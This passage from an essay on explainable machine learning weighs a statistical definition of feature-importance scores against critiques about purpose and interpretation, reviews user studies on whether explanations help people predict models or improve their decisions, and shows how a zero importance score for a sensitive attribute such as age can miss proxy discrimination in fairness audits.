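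With squared error, r is never lower than b. For yes-or-no decisions, the two are equal exactly when people with the same legitimate characteristics have the same chance of a favourable decision, whatever their group. Fairness researchers call this conditional statistical parity. The paper suggests testing whether r equals b to find out whether a university's admissions decisions depend on race. This test has the difficulty described earlier for scores that can't be negative.

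To compare several decision-makers, the paper treats them as one combined decision-maker and shuffles a fact for one person at a time. For losses that add up across people, the resulting ranking matches the ranking by r − b, but ranking by the ratio r/b can give a different order. Suppose a second judge releases 20% of women and 5% of men.

| Judge | b | r | r − b | r/b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases 70% of women, 50% of men | 0.230 | 0.250 | 0.020 | 1.09 |
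| Releases 20% of women, 5% of men | 0.104 | 0.115 | 0.011 | 1.11 |

The first judge relies more on gender by the difference, but the second does by the ratio.

The paper applies the method to interruptions by US Supreme Court Justices during oral argument and reports a smaller effect of gender than earlier studies had found. It also compares how much each Justice relies on an advocate's gender, on the advocate's experience, and on whether the Justice and the advocate agree. These reliance scores can be compared directly because they are all in units of the loss, whereas regression coefficients for gender and experience are in different units.

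A score can also use a loss that reflects the purpose of the decision. When judges decide whether to detain defendants before trial, the loss could count unnecessary detentions and missed court dates. A negative score would then mean that a judge makes more mistakes by using a piece of information.

One can change an input to a machine-learning model and observe the new output, but with a judge one can only compare different cases. A claim about what the judge relies on is therefore causal and requires the assumptions of the previous section. Suppose a judge reacts to how defendants behave in court, which nobody records, and that behavior differs on average between men and women. The judge would then appear to rely on gender even while ignoring it. Conversely, if the recorded facts include something the judge's bias acts through, such as a harsher charge that the same judge approved earlier,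 r could equal b even though gender influenced the outcome.

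## Whether an importance score explains anything

A shuffling score of 8 for income is an exact statement about a lender's model, but it may not explain the model to anyone. Ghidini writes that evaluation becomes "entirely objective" once an explanation is a defined number, so she thinks human studies are unnecessary. An explanation is then wrong if and only if its estimate doesn't converge to the true value or isn't close enough to it. By this standard, an estimate of 7.9 for a true score of 8 is a good explanation even if it surprises everyone who sees it.

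Her definition guarantees that the score is right but not that anyone can use it, and she concedes much of this herself. She accepts that statistics can't supply the purpose of an explanation, which depends on the application. She also admits that a heat map is easier to grasp than an expected difference in a summary statistic, that users of her definition need statistical training, and that an explanation is of little use if it is too complex to understand.

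### Precision and purpose

In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) call the idea that explanations can be purpose-free the most important misconception in the field. They think a method should serve at least one purpose, though it need not serve every purpose. If its inventors can't think of a situation where it would help someone, Freiesleben and König think they should discard it.

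The running example shows how a correct score can fail to serve its purpose. Suppose a lender wants to stop asking for income ($X_1$). Its expected squared error will rise by 2.56 if it can retrain its model, or by 4 if it has to keep the old model and fill in the average income. The shuffling score of 8 measures neither increase, however precisely the lender estimates it.

Purposes can also conflict. Freiesleben and König give the example of counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. An explanation for applicants who want to know how to get a loan should leave out age, because they can't change it, but applicants who suspect discrimination need an explanation that includes age.

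Ghidini can reply that analysts who use her formula have to state their question, because choosing the perturbation, the summary statistic, the difference and the average defines what the score measures. Freiesleben and König partly agree. They reject the view that every paper on explanations needs human studies, because what counts as an explanation is a conceptual question that philosophy and mathematics can address, though they think experiments are needed to find out which explanations are good for a particular person. They also accept that researchers can compare two estimators of the same quantity by speed and accuracy alone.

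The remaining disagreement is about where to start. Freiesleben and König begin with a purpose and derive the measure from it, whereas Ghidini begins with a formula and leaves the purpose to the user. In practice, many users will accept a software package's default settings, so a programmer will decide what their score measures.

### What one number leaves out

Another objection comes from research on how people explain things to each other. Tim Miller's 2019 survey of this research, which Ghidini cites, found that people want contrastive and selective explanations. They ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they expect one or two causes instead of a complete list.

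A global score does not explain contrasts between individual cases, such as why the lender approved one applicant and rejected another. Suppose the lender approves applicants for whom $2x_1 + x_2$ is positive. Two applicants both have $x_1 = 0$, but $x_2$ is −1 for one and 1 for the other, so the lender rejects the first and approves the second. The difference in outcome is due entirely to $X_2$, even though $X_1$ has a shuffling score four times as high.

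The analyst can use the formula to answer this question by giving the rejected applicant the other applicant's values, one variable at a time, and keeping the sign of the change. $X_1$ then scores 0 and $X_2$ scores 2. But the person asking has to supply the comparison, and a different comparison would give different scores. Choosing which one or two causes to mention is harder, because it depends on what the listener already knows. Ghidini leaves the statistical treatment of counterfactual explanations to future work and expects it to be difficult.

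A single number also omits the direction and shape of a variable's effect and how that effect depends on other variables. In the table, the inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the score is the mean squared change in the prediction after shuffling $X_1$.

| Model | Score of $X_1$ | Change in output when $x_1$ goes from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | 8 | +4 |
| $-2x_1$ | 8 | −4 |
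| $\sqrt{2}\,x_1^2$ | 8 | 0 |
| $2x_1x_2$ | 8 | $4x_2$, so the sign depends on $x_2$ |

If $X_1$ is income, an applicant would want to know which of these models the lender uses, and the score doesn't distinguish them. The natural remedy is to report more than one statistic. Ghidini counts partial dependence curves among her statistical explanations, and such a curve would distinguish the first three models. The curve is flat for $2x_1x_2$, so the analyst would also need curves for individual cases. Each addition makes the explanation more complete but harder to read.

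### A stated question and a trained reader

Sebastian Bordt, Eric Raidl and Ulrike von Luxburg share Ghidini's starting point but draw a more cautious conclusion. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, they argue that explanation methods are statistics of functions whether or not they help anyone. To be useful, a statistic needs what they call an interpretation, which means that it expresses an intuitive concept in mathematical form and that the connection between the two is clear.

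A model's expected error on new cases has an interpretation, because a low value means that the next prediction will probably be right. Counterfactual explanations have one too, since they describe what would have to change to get a different prediction. Bordt and his co-authors argue that many popular methods for assigning importance to features lack one, including LIME and SHAP, which divides a single prediction among the variables by the Shapley rule. These methods are all meant to show which features matter, but they often give very different results, so they can't all formalise the same concept.

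The paper describes two ways to argue that a formula captures a concept. One is to show that several independent attempts to formalise the concept are equivalent, as happened with computability in the 1930s. The other is to list the properties any formalisation should have and prove that only one formula has them all.

"Importance" fails the first test as a general concept, because shuffling and retraining give different quantities when variables are correlated. The total index does better, because several procedures lead to it under squared error if the model is ideal. Shapley values rely on the second kind of argument, which convinces only those who accept the axioms. The paper's criticism therefore applies more to the word "importance" than to every score with that name. For example, "the rise in expected squared error if we retrain without income" is a clear concept that a number can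 express.

Even a statistic with a clear meaning can mislead readers. The paper gives the example of the p-value, which many scientists misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The paper concludes that each explanation method should come with the specific question it answers, and that most methods will mainly help people with training in data science. Benchmarks can't replace specifying the question. The mean and the median answer different questions, so a contest on sample datasets couldn't decide which is the better summary. Similarly, Ghidini's simulations can show that an estimate of 8 is correct, but not that it is the number someone needs.

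Published research suggests that the worry about readers is justified. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviewed business research that used SHAP or LIME and found that researchers interpreted the attributions as measures of strength in 97.8% of the papers and inferred a direction of influence from them in 75.4%. Its examples of controversial claims include the advice to choose features with positive mean SHAP values because they have positive effects on the outcome. If SHAP values are computed from conditional expectations, as in Bordt and his co-authors' definition, every variable's values average exactly 0 over the population, so a positive mean reflects the choice of cases rather than the direction of the effect.

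### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Experiments can test whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour, notice its mistakes or make better decisions. Most of these experiments use explanations of single predictions, such as heat maps, so they provide only indirect evidence about global importance scores.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether more accurate explanations help people predict a model's decisions. They showed 200 participants curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. A curve's class depended on whether one stretch of it contained an added peak or an added valley. Random ups and downs of similar size made this stretch hard to find, but an accurate heat map highlighted it. The researchers had simulated the AI's decisions, so they knew which stretch was the correct explanation and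 could shift the highlighting away from it by a chosen amount.

Each participant saw heat maps of only one level of accuracy. They practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without it. Guessing would get about 50% correct.

| Overlap of the heat map with the true stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
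| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Correctness mattered, since participants with 70% overlap did much worse than those with 100%. The difference between 85% and 100% was too uncertain to interpret. But even with 100% overlap, which is as correct as Ghidini's standard could require, some participants predicted very well while others stayed close to guessing. Baer and colleagues could not say why. One possible reason is that the heat map showed where the relevant stretch was but not whether a peak or a valley meant class A. Participants had to work that out themselves, much as a reader of an importance score has to find the direction of the effect elsewhere.

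### Whether explanations improve decisions

To notice a model's mistakes, people must rely on it less when it is wrong. Baer and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people rely on an AI more, whether or not it was right. Other studies found that explanations reduced overreliance. In an experiment with comments that an AI had rated for toxicity, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) found that highlighting important features did not help people detect the AI's misclassifications.

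The best summary of how explanations affect decisions is *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 33 studies of classification tasks. People who received an AI's prediction with an explanation outperformed people without any help by 0.52 standard deviations of individual performance, but this difference includes the effect of the prediction itself. They outperformed people who received only the prediction by 0.09 standard deviations, based on 7,706 participants. If individual accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an advantage of 0.09 is about 1.4 points.

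The advantage was largest, at 0.28, in studies with a high risk of bias. In those with a low risk, it was only 0.05 and not statistically significant. Explanations that show feature importance had an average effect of 0.11, compared with 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences were not significant. Haag excluded studies in which people had to predict the model's output, so these results don't address the question Baer and colleagues asked.

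*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a systematic review of heat maps for image classifiers, similarly found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, but the properties of the explanations had surprisingly little impact.

Medical studies look more favourable. In the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance and four found no significant change. However, this count ignores the studies' size and quality, and in some of them the benefit may have come from the AI's prediction rather than its explanation. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* measured the two effects separately. The balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. With explanations added, 34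 of the dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

Part of the variation may depend on whether people can learn from their mistakes. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI against the better of the two working alone. When people saw explanations but never learned the correct answers, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. When they also learned the answers, it did 0.30 better, but the uncertainty interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Only ten of the studies gave such feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

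An explanation also has to tell people something they can't see for themselves. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures the value of an explanation by how much it improves a specific decision. It re-analysed two experiments. In one, people had to detect deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation improved their accuracy. In the other, people judged whether texts were positive or negative, and explanations hardly helped, adding little to what people could work out by reading the text.

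The evidence contradicts the claim that a correct explanation doesn't need to be tested on people, at least when its purpose is to help them understand or decide. It doesn't show that importance scores are useless. Few of these studies tested trained analysts, and an engineer who uses the scores to find a faulty input has different needs from a participant in an online experiment.

### Testing whether a sensitive attribute scores zero

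Ghidini also suggests using importance scores to assess fairness. An auditor would test the null hypothesis that the score of a sensitive attribute, such as gender or age, is zero. A significant score would be evidence against the model. She calls such methods "fairly naive and limited" and offers them only as a starting point.

For example, let $X_1$ be income and $X_2$ age, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.6. The lender's model is $f = 2x_1$, and it approves everyone with a positive output. The model ignores age, so every perturbation score of age is 0 and the model passes the test whatever data the auditor collects.

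Yet the mean output is 1.2 higher for applicants with $X_2 = 1$ than for those with $X_2 = 0$. The lender approves 77% of the first group and 50% of the second. Income acts as a proxy for age, carrying information about age into the decision.

The table compares this model with two others that do use age. The score is the mean squared change in the output after shuffling age. The first-order index is a share of the output's variance.

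| Model | Score of age | Gap in mean output between $X_2 = 1$ and $X_2 = 0$ | First-order index of age | Approved at $X_2 = 1$ | Approved at $X_2 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | 0 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 77% | 50% |
| $2x_1 + 0.1x_2$ | 0.02 | 1.3 | 0.40 | 79% | 50% |
| $2x_1 - 1.2x_2$ | 2.88 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The model $2x_1 - 1.2x_2$ has by far the highest score, but it uses age only to cancel the advantage that older applicants get from their higher incomes, so its output is independent of age. With enough data, the test would also reject $2x_1 + 0.1x_2$, although removing age from this model would only reduce the gap from 1.3 to 1.2.

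Whether the test is right depends on what fairness requires. If the lender may use income but must treat people with the same income alike, then $2x_1$ is fair and $2x_1 - 1.2x_2$ is not, as the test indicates. If fairness instead requires that people of different ages have the same chance of approval, which researchers call demographic parity, the test is wrong about both models.

An auditor concerned with demographic parity needs a statistic that measures what age reveals about the output. The simplest is the difference in approval rates between age groups. The first-order index also detects the proxy in $2x_1$, but it compares only mean outputs and would miss a model whose outputs are more spread out for one age group. A measure of the separation between the output's overall distribution and its distribution at each age would also detect that difference in spread. All of these statistics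 require the applicants' ages, even if the model does not use them.

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* lists treating a zero score for a protected attribute as proof of fairness as a common misreading of explanations. It recommends using established fairness measures to detect unfairness and explanations to find its causes. For the model $2x_1$, suppose an auditor uses the gap of 1.2 as the summary statistic and shuffles each input in turn. Income then gets a score of 1.2 and age gets 0. The zero for age is informative here because the auditor already knows there is a gap and is looking for the input that produces it.
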